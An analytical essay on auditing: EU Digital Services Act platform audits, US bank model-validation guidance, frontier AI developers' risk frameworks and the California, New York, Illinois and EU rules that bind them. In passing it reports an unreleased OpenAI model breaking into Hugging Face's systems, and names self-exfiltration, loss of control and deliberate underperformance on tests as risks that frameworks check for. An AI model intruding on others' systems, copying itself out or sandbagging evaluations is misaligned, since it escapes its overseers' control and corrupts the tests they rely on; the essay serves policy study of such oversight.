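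The DSA's strictest duties, including the yearly reasonable-assurance audit under Article 37, apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the report is not fully positive, the auditor recommends specific measures, and the platform has a month to write an implementation report saying what it will do. It may reject a recommendation but must explain why and describe any alternative measures it has taken.

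The audit report published by X (2025), the social network formerly called Twitter, describes what was audited as the "systems and processes implemented to comply with the obligations in the Act". The auditor gave no assurance on X's implementation report. A platform can therefore promise improvements that nobody checks before the next audit, and the auditor may not check them then either.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the second-round audits of 23 services. KPMG firms audit some of these platforms, so it has an interest in how the results look. Of the opinions on individual duties, 79% were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative, down from 11% negative in the first round. Yet 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, because failing one duty is usually enough to make the overall opinion negative.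 The overall opinion is therefore of very little use for comparing platforms.

In the counts for individual duties, a single failure may also be counted several times. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in the first round and the highest share in the second, but its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty within the article.

Auditors were most critical of duties that they could check against records. One rule requires platforms to tell people promptly what they decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43% of opinions on this rule were negative, up from 15%. The law's broadest duty requires platforms to identify "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or civic debate. Only 5% of opinions on that duty were negative, while 45% were positive with comments and 18% of services received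 no opinion. Platforms are unlikely to be much better at assessing their effects on society than at sending notices. The difference probably arises because auditors can count late notices but have no settled benchmark for a good risk assessment.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found much the same in all 19 first-round reports. On systemic risk, auditors mostly checked whether the platform had documented a process and linked each risk to a response. The law also requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to carry one out. They did not say whether any particular launch should have had one, which would have required deciding what counts as critical.

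### How auditors checked recommender systems

A recommender system is the software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. In the first round, between 13% and 25% of opinions on the various recommender rules were negative, and in the second round none were. KPMG reports that platforms still explain too little about how much weight their systems give to different factors. On these rules, auditors always did at least some "substantive" testing, which means checking the result directly, rather than relying entirely on a platform's internal controls, such as a required sign-off before a change.

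*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first-round reports on four services to see what such checks involved. The accounting firm EY audited three of the services and KPMG audited the fourth.

| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the service recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Confirmed that the setting was available and easy to reach | Could not confirm that the settings worked throughout the audit period |
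| No ads based on profiling for users known to be minors | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no ads to users it identifies as minors | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, so its age detection went unexamined |
| No ads targeted by profiling with sensitive data, such as health | Confirmed that advertisers cannot select such categories | Relied on a contract that makes the data controller responsible for the data | Tested that the system blocks forbidden keywords |

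None of the checks on sensitive data could rule out indirect targeting. An advertiser who can't select "diabetes" might reach many of the same people by selecting an interest in sugar-free recipes. An auditor would have to look at who received the ads to detect this.

Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted they couldn't verify something, while YouTube received positive ones on claims without published statistics to support them. Four reports by two firms can't establish a general pattern, and the confidential versions may contain evidence that the public ones leave out. Still, KPMG's approach to TikTok seems closer to reasonable assurance, since an auditor without enough evidence has no basis for a positive opinion. A reader who compared only the verdicts might wrongly conclude that TikTok's settings worked worse than YouTube's.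 The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, warns that the value of these audits depends on which firm conducts them and how it defines key terms.

### A setting that passed but did not last

The DSA also requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using data about a person to predict what will interest them. Facebook and Instagram each offered one, but campaign groups pointed out that the choice did not persist. A user who had switched profiling off would later find the profiled feed back and have to switch again. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) cites this as a prime example of what auditors overlooked, since EY did not mention the problem.

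The terms of the audit help explain why. Under its agreement with Meta, the owner of both services, EY was to give no opinions on legal interpretation. For its audit criteria, EY copied the text of the law and added Meta's definitions where Meta had supplied them. The law requires the platform to provide an option, and the option existed. An auditor who had first asked what the option was for would probably have concluded that a user's choice should last. The auditor could then have checked this with a phone in perhaps a day, by choosing the unprofiled feed, closing the app and opening it again later.

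Holznagel says only that the platforms "seemingly" broke the rule, and the audit reports don't show how many users the resets affected. The case still shows that a control can exist, be easy to find and satisfy an auditor while doing little for the people it is supposed to protect. An audit of the company's processes might have missed the problem too, because Meta could have assigned a manager to the feature, documented it and approved it properly, and the setting would still have reset.

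Other statements in the reports make such gaps more likely. EY's report on YouTube gives no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithms, and KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. Holznagel calls this a "white flag". EY's reason was that algorithms may not work consistently or as intended, which seems a better reason to test them than to exclude them.

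In the auditors' defence, the Commission's audit rules tell them to base their criteria partly on the platform's own benchmarks, and most of the detailed rules on systemic risk concern how the platform assessed its risks, not whether it reached the right conclusions. Auditors who guess what a vague duty means may also guess wrong. Holznagel replies that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, which they cannot do without interpreting it, and that competing interpretations would help everyone reach a common one.

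The platform's benchmarks are at least useful to outsiders, because regulators and campaigners can now challenge them. Facebook's report shows that the company defines handling a complaint "without undue delay" as handling it within 72 hours. Facebook counts a user as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, and then blocks the user for 24 hours.

Solarova and colleagues propose testing outcomes directly by simulating users and recording what the algorithm shows them. For example, an auditor could create accounts for a 15-year-old and a 25-year-old, have both watch the same videos and compare the ads. Small choices, such as how long each session lasts, can change the result, but the method doesn't rely on the platform's own explanations, which can be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos"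 for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never posted a comment.

### Where auditors gave no opinion

In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on the main systemic-risk duties because the Commission was already investigating those platforms. EY skipped 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, and KPMG skipped six in its audit of TikTok. Both firms were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body they belong to. EY explained that the Commission might have important evidence that EY had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

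Holznagel finds nothing in the DSA that allows auditors to skip a duty for this reason, and EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully. The practice also leaves out the areas where the regulator has the strongest suspicions. A reader who sees mostly positive opinions on the remaining duties may think the platform complies better than it does.

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, showed that an auditor could reach a conclusion during an investigation by giving X the only negative opinions on systemic risk that any platform received. X said it had a separate assessment of its data-related risks but failed to produce it. X also left up more borderline posts while limiting their spread. It counted this policy only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI expected it to consider whether leaving the posts up could also create risk.

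X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. In its implementation report, X cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about the law and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, another member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating. Of the 19 platforms with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. The DSA doesn't require a platform to keep its auditor, and changing auditors can protect independence, but in this case the change replaced critical findings with no conclusion.

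KPMG's comparison shows that X received no negative opinions on individual duties in the second round. On 5 December 2025, shortly after the reports came out, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, partly because its public archive of ads lacked essential information. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because X's auditor, BDO, had withheld its judgement on matters under investigation. But they show that having no negative opinions on individual duties can be weak evidence of compliance. BDO's overall opinion on X was negative because of those investigations. EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram because they were also under investigation.

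The Commission has since reached provisional conclusions on duties that auditors had skipped. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok did not adequately assess how features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and its highly personalized recommender system could harm users' wellbeing. In July 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram and suggested that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender system less focused on engagement. A company can respond to preliminary findings before any final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

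*Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the Commission treats addictive design as a systemic risk under Articles 34 and 35. The first-round auditors of TikTok, Facebook and Instagram had given no opinion on those articles, so the Commission's view did not contradict them. Nobody knows whether a full audit would have found the same problem a year or two earlier.

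### Model validation in banks

Bank supervision relies mainly on checks inside the company. American banks use models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate losses, and supervisors have published guidance on managing them since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced the 2011 version. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

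The central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who know enough to find a model's faults, are independent enough to report them and have enough influence to get them fixed. These reviewers may work for the same bank as the model's developers. The bank's internal auditors then check whether this process works, generally without repeating it, and government examiners supervise the bank as a whole. Under the guidance, the rigor of the review matters more than the reviewers' place in the organization.

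Banks usually validate a model before they first use it. The validators examine its conceptual soundness, meaning whether its assumptions, data and design suit its purpose. They also compare its predictions with what happened, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. Suppose a credit model predicted that 300 of 10,000 borrowers would default, and 450 did. The bank should find out why the prediction was too low, and may need to adjust or replace the model. Because customers and markets change, monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the model.

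A bank that buys a model from a vendor may not receive the code or training data, but the guidance still calls for validating the model and continuing to compare its results with actual outcomes.

Outcomes analysis makes this process less likely than a platform audit to approve something that doesn't work. But the guidance acknowledges that material risk can remain after rigorous validation, and that a sound model becomes risky if a bank uses it for the wrong purpose. It also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so the checks mainly protect the bank. Discrimination law still applies, but a bank can validate a model's predictions thoroughly without finding out whether the model discriminates, because refused applicants never appear in the default figures.

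The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they won't criticize a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its credit model must therefore show that the omission was unsafe or unlawful. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models that included an appendix on compliance issues.

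The new guidance covers machine learning unless it is generative or agentic. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI takes actions on its own to carry out tasks. For now, the guidance applies to a machine-learning model that decides whether to grant a loan, but not to a generative chatbot that advises the customer on which loan to apply for. The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to decide which controls such tools need. The OCC said in its bulletin that the agencies planned to ask soon for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

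## Company risk frameworks and government standards

American bank supervisors have let each bank decide how to control generative AI, and legislators have given frontier AI developers similar freedom. Each developer writes its own risk framework, which states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. California, New York and the EU attach legal duties to these frameworks. An auditor may therefore have to judge a company by rules that the company wrote and can change.

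### How a framework works

A framework begins with a list of severe risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. For each risk, the company sets capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do to pose a serious danger. Staff then test each new model. They might ask it to work out why an experiment with a virus failed, or compare volunteers who use the model with those who have only a search engine. If the model reaches a threshold, the company must have safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or tighter security around the model's weights. Someone then decides whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model or continue training it.

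The thresholds can be numbers or descriptions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores and that most other companies do not. Scores are easier to audit than descriptions, because anyone with the model and the questions can repeat the test. But a model's score on biology questions may poorly predict how much it would help someone in a laboratory.

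Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft a "Risk Report" every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. If a large part of the argument for going ahead is that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve the report. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and leadership decides.

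### Biological and chemical weapons in three frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar thresholds for these weapons. At the lower threshold, which OpenAI calls "High", a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background make a known type of weapon. At Anthropic's higher threshold, a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, and could develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers a model that lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or that can do all the engineering without human help.

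Both companies measure this help against what was available at a fixed date. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. Without a fixed baseline, a company could compare each model with the one before, find only a small improvement every time and never reach the threshold.

Google DeepMind calls its red lines "critical capability levels". Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*, reports that Google has added "tracked" levels below some of them, including the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against both kinds of level. It also covers independent external tests and the possibility that the model deliberately underperformed.

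The safeguards differ more than the thresholds. At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises filters, access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security for the model's weights. At the higher one, it promises protections at least as strong, applied to more uses of the model. Its policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry. For the higher threshold, these suggest roughly the fourth of five security levels devised by the research organization RAND, which should withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, so an auditor who held the company to its own plan would have no reason to check for that level of security.

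OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for AI systems at the High level. For systems at the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development and calls for halting further development until the company has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

### How the frameworks have changed

Anthropic has published nine versions of its risk policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some of the changes went beyond clarifying the wording and altered what the company promised. Until February 2026, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment, arguing that a careful company that paused alone could leave less careful ones to set the pace of AI development. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors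 and lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI's 2025 framework already had a similar exception. According to The Decoder, it lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase.

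It can be hard to tell whether a company changed a commitment because it learned something or because the commitment was inconvenient. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) records that on 14 May 2025 the company narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic called a minor revision. Eight days later it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Sophisticated insiders are very difficult to stop, so the new wording may have been more realistic. But an outsider can't tell from the wording whether Anthropic had decided that the original goal was wrong or that the company couldn't meet it in time.

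OpenAI's thresholds had a clearer effect in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Its upcoming model Astra appeared to be near the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. The pause is good evidence that a framework can affect what a company does. But in August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, which mostly dated from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. An auditor would need to know which version applied on the day of each decision.

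Companies also make important safety decisions that their frameworks don't require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. Since April, Anthropic's policy has explicitly allowed it to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. If Anthropic has complete discretion over a pause, an auditor of the framework can't fault it for ending the pause early.

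### Compliance and adequacy

An auditor could ask whether a developer followed its framework, whether the framework is adequate for the risk, or whether the developer meets a standard that someone else wrote, and the answers may differ.

A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, promises in its framework to test every new model on 200 multiple-choice questions about virology. If a model gets more than 90% right, the safety team will meet to discuss safeguards and the chief executive will decide whether to release it. The latest model gets 168 right, or 84%, and Larkfield releases it. The auditor checks the questions, the scoring and the dates, and finds that the company kept every promise.

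The framework is still weak. Multiple-choice questions mostly test recall, nobody has shown that the danger begins at 90%, and even a perfect score would lead only to a meeting. Larkfield's next model answers 186 questions correctly, or 93%. Before releasing it, the company raises the threshold to 95%, publishes the new version of the framework and explains that the old questions had become too easy. That explanation may be true, and Larkfield has again done everything it promised.

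Compliance is easier to audit because most of the evidence is in the company's records. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic's own review of its first year, published in 2024, shows that procedural compliance can be a poor guide to outcomes. The company found that it had completed one set of tests three days late, a clear breach that hardly mattered. It also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Leaving these out can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic judged that all of its lapses posed minimal risk, and then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

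An outside check of adequacy requires much more judgement than a procedural review. In February 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report in which it argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. A procedural review might have missed the problem, because Anthropic had written and published a report as promised.

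Compliance is harder to separate from adequacy when judging whether a promise was kept is a matter of opinion. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic now mostly asks developers to make a "strong argument" that their models are safe, instead of listing specific safeguards. Checking whether a developer has done this requires deciding whether the argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

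### Publishing a framework and following it: California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes some of these promises legally binding. It applies to developers that have used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, or have begun such a training run (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

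The law specifies the subjects a framework must cover, but mostly leaves the content to the company. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its weights and takes account of national and international standards. It must also cover "catastrophic risks". The law firm alert *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with CBRN weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI commits without supervision, or a model that evades human control.

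Larkfield could probably satisfy this law by adding a few paragraphs on each missing subject. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes this kind of objection in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), which calls transparency alone "insufficient".

Under SB 53, it also matters which document is binding, because Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a compliance framework separate from their main safety policy. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses a different document to comply with SB 53. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework can go beyond them and may define catastrophic risk differently. An auditor checking compliance with SB 53 would therefore start with the compliance document. A company that broke a promise found only in its voluntary policy might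 not violate the requirement to follow its compliance framework, but the law separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Companies must review their frameworks every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one, and the state does not have to approve it. Larkfield's change from 90% to 95% would be legal if the company published it and gave its reasons.

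New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach, including on how developers may rewrite their frameworks. Kodama and Chen note that it requires more detail in the framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's usual 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

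These laws can miss risky models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that DeepSeek's latest models at the time would have fallen below California's computing threshold, although government tests found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general change which developers the law covered. According to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators replaced that power with an annual report recommending changes, so changing the threshold now requires another law.

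### The EU code and the NIST framework

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta has not, and must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

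The code is much more specific than SB 53 about how a company should manage risk. Signatories must address the risks of CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must protect their model weights from outside criminals and from insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. Qualified independent evaluators must test each new model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the company has already assessed. These evaluators need enough staff, computing power and information, and the code recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access before release. Where appropriate, they should also have access to the model's activations and to a version with most of its usual refusals removed.

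Larkfield would fail on several of these points. Its tests involve no outsiders, and it would struggle to show that a meeting is a safeguard. The code also requires each signatory to assess, at least once a year, whether it followed its framework and whether the framework is adequate for the risks. Larkfield would make this assessment itself and might still approve of its own framework, but the Commission's AI Office can disagree.

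The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is general guidance for any organization that builds or uses AI. Under its four headings, an organization assigns responsibility (govern), identifies what a system does and whom it could harm (map), measures the risks (measure), then decides what to do about them (manage). NIST deliberately leaves each organization to decide how much risk is acceptable. An auditor can check whether Larkfield followed the guidance, but can't tell from the guidance alone whether Larkfield's 90% threshold was reasonable. SB 53 makes the guidance somewhat more relevant by requiring companies to explain how they take account of national standards.

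| Standard | If a company rewrites its framework | If it breaks its framework |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | It publishes any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Essentially the same as in California | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU code | It gives the AI Office the full text within five business days, records what changed and why, and keeps the framework at least up to the state of the art | The AI Office may investigate whether it has broken the AI Act |
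| NIST framework | Nothing | Nothing |

Only the EU code puts any real limit on how far a company can weaken its risk framework when rewriting it. That limit depends on the state of the art, which people will disagree about because the field is only a few years old. Harmonised standards could eventually make the limit more precise, if the EU adopts them for the models the code covers.

### The argument for regulating through companies' own plans

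*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned, recommended an approach that it called "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, defend SB 53 as an example of it. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also helped lead the California report and now works at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. The argument has three premises:

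1. Frontier developers know more than anyone else about the risks of their models and how to reduce them.
2. The science changes too fast for legislators to fix particular tests and safeguards in law.
3. If companies must publish their plans and report what happens, other people can check them.

The law should require each company to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it. Legal scholars call this management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argued in *Management-Based Regulation* that it works best where firms differ greatly and regulators can't easily measure results. Food safety is a standard example, because each factory has its own hazards and inspectors can't test every product. The risk of an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened is also hard to measure. But there are only a few frontier developers, and they build fairly similar products, so a common rule would suit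 them better than it would suit thousands of different food factories.

Some evidence suggests that requiring plans can work. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, found that American factories reduced their toxic releases more in states that required them to plan for pollution prevention. Researchers could measure this because factories report their releases in pounds. It would be much harder to tell whether SB 53 had reduced the risk of a pandemic.

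Few people dispute that companies know most about their own models, but a company may have reasons to understate a risk it knows about. Behn, Haselmann and Vig found in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022) that German banks systematically underreported their risks when they could use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed, and that the banks that stood to gain most underreported more. A frontier developer has a similar incentive, since a finding that its model has crossed a threshold could delay a release. Companies can also be wrong about their models, as OpenAI discovered when one of its models broke into Hugging Face.

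Defenders of SB 53 can reply that employees also know about these risks. The law protects California staff who assess or manage them if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. This should make it harder to hide a risk that many employees know about, but it won't help if the company avoided running the test that would have revealed the risk. The EU code's outside evaluators address that problem better.

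The science is changing quickly, which is a strong reason not to put a test score into a statute. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad policies if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Many of the tests and thresholds that companies chose in 2023 are already out of date, and a law that had copied them would be too. But leaving these choices to companies lets them loosen a rule just as it begins to matter. ARI argues that in the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them, and that no outside rule prevented this.

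Companies might promise less if they could never revise a promise, and public revisions let outsiders compare the versions and criticize the changes. These are reasonable arguments for allowing revisions, but they don't explain why the company alone should decide when to make them. A legislature could leave the thresholds out of the law and still require a regulator or an independent body to approve any change that weakens them. It could also set duties that don't depend on the latest science, such as letting qualified outsiders test a model for 20 days before its release, which would not become obsolete as the tests improve.

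The premise about checking seems the weakest of the three. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical incidents to the state, and send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. But all of this information comes from the companies, and GovAI makes the same point about Anthropic's Risk Reports. New York City's hiring law already showed that publication achieves little if no one has the resources or authority to follow it up.

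METR's review of Anthropic's report is some evidence to the contrary, because an outside group read a company's argument and publicly found it inadequate. But METR also used unpublished material that Anthropic chose to share. Another company could have refused to share it, and a researcher with only the public version would have had less information.

Singer and colleagues accept that California should not stop at SB 53 and needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. They see the law partly as a way to collect evidence for better laws. This makes their argument more modest and easier to defend, but it depends on someone checking what companies disclose. Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, and Illinois will not until 2028.

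## Audits of frontier developers: laws, bills and pledges

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California and Virginia have passed laws about AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one, and Congress is considering several bills. The EU's AI Office can examine models itself. Six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Of these measures, only the Illinois law requires developers to give a private auditor access and publish the findings, and that requirement doesn't begin until 2028.

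### Which developers Illinois covers, and when

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has much the same thresholds as California's SB 53. The training threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes any later training the developer does to adapt or improve a model, and the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large" includes its affiliates' revenue.

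Only large developers, as defined by revenue, need an audit. A young company that spent $2 billion training a model but earned only $100 million would have to publish a basic report on the model and tell the state about serious incidents, but it would not have to hire an auditor. Revenue is a sensible measure of who can afford an audit, but it doesn't reliably show how dangerous a model is.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From that date, large developers must file a statement of their owners and contacts with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and pay a share of the agency's costs of administering the law. The agency should therefore avoid the shortage of money that New York City's department blamed for its weak enforcement of the hiring law. However, the fees go to the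 agency, and only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties.

The duties to publish and follow a risk framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started work that month would have only a few days of compliance with the framework rules to examine. The Act requires developers to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first report on a full year may not appear until 2029. A company that becomes large after 1 January 2028 has 90 days before it needs an auditor.

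### What an Illinois auditor checks

Auditors assess compliance with Section 10 of the Act, whose duties closely follow those in SB 53. A large developer must publish a framework and follow it, report on each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the framework is any good. Suppose a model scores 93% and Larkfield, the hypothetical developer with the weak virology test, releases it without holding the meeting it promised. The auditor should report that. The auditor has nothing to report if Larkfield holds the meeting and releases the model anyway, or if it raises its threshold to 95% and publishes its reasons before the release.

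Some of the Act's duties also fall outside the audit because they are not in Section 10. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. If someone's life is in imminent danger, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. They also may not punish staff who report dangers. An auditor could give a clean report to a developer that had missed the 72-hour deadline, unless the developer's framework promised to meet it.

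The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any "material deviations", explain why they happened and recommend improvements. The Act defines neither phrase, which leaves much to the auditor's judgment. Of the lapses that Anthropic found in the first year of its own policy, most people would call the missing test techniques material and the three-day delay immaterial, but an auditor who mainly checked dates against deadlines might do the reverse.

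The most promising part of the report is probably the "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, which must cover whether the company has named senior people to carry out the framework and given them enough power to do it. The auditor has to judge how good these controls are, and so can criticize a company that has kept every promise. For example, the head of safety may have signed every form on time but have no authority to delay a release. A careful auditor would discover this by comparing what the head of safety recommended with what the company did.

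*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), an alert from the law firm Cooley, describes the law as part of a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. That is a fair description for the company's conduct, but evidence about the models themselves will still come mostly from tests that the company designed and ran.

### Who may audit in Illinois, and what they may see

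The developer chooses and pays its auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models.

The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed standards for auditing financial statements, but there are no generally accepted standards for auditing the safety of frontier models. The first auditors will have to adapt those for financial audits or rely on their own.

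The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. New York's hiring auditors usually get far less. But the developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and restrict note-taking, copying and removal. These precautions make sense for documents that describe how a model could help to build a weapon. They also make it slow to compare thousands of test records, and they may leave the auditor with little evidence if the company later disputes a finding.

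The Illinois General Assembly did not mention access to models, source code or staff. An auditor could argue that testing a model is reasonably necessary to check a claim about it. The developer could reply that the audit concerns compliance, and that its records of the test are enough to check that. Auditors might get interviews more easily, since it is hard to assess whether senior staff have real power without talking to them. Companies and auditors will probably settle these points in their contracts.

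### Publication and penalties in Illinois

The developer must publish the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions, along with a high-level summary. The report lists the auditors, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it. Readers should therefore be able to tell whether an audit sampled internal records or relied on the company's published documents.

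The developer, not the auditor, makes the redactions. It may remove material when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep an unredacted copy for as long as it offers a frontier model, plus five years.

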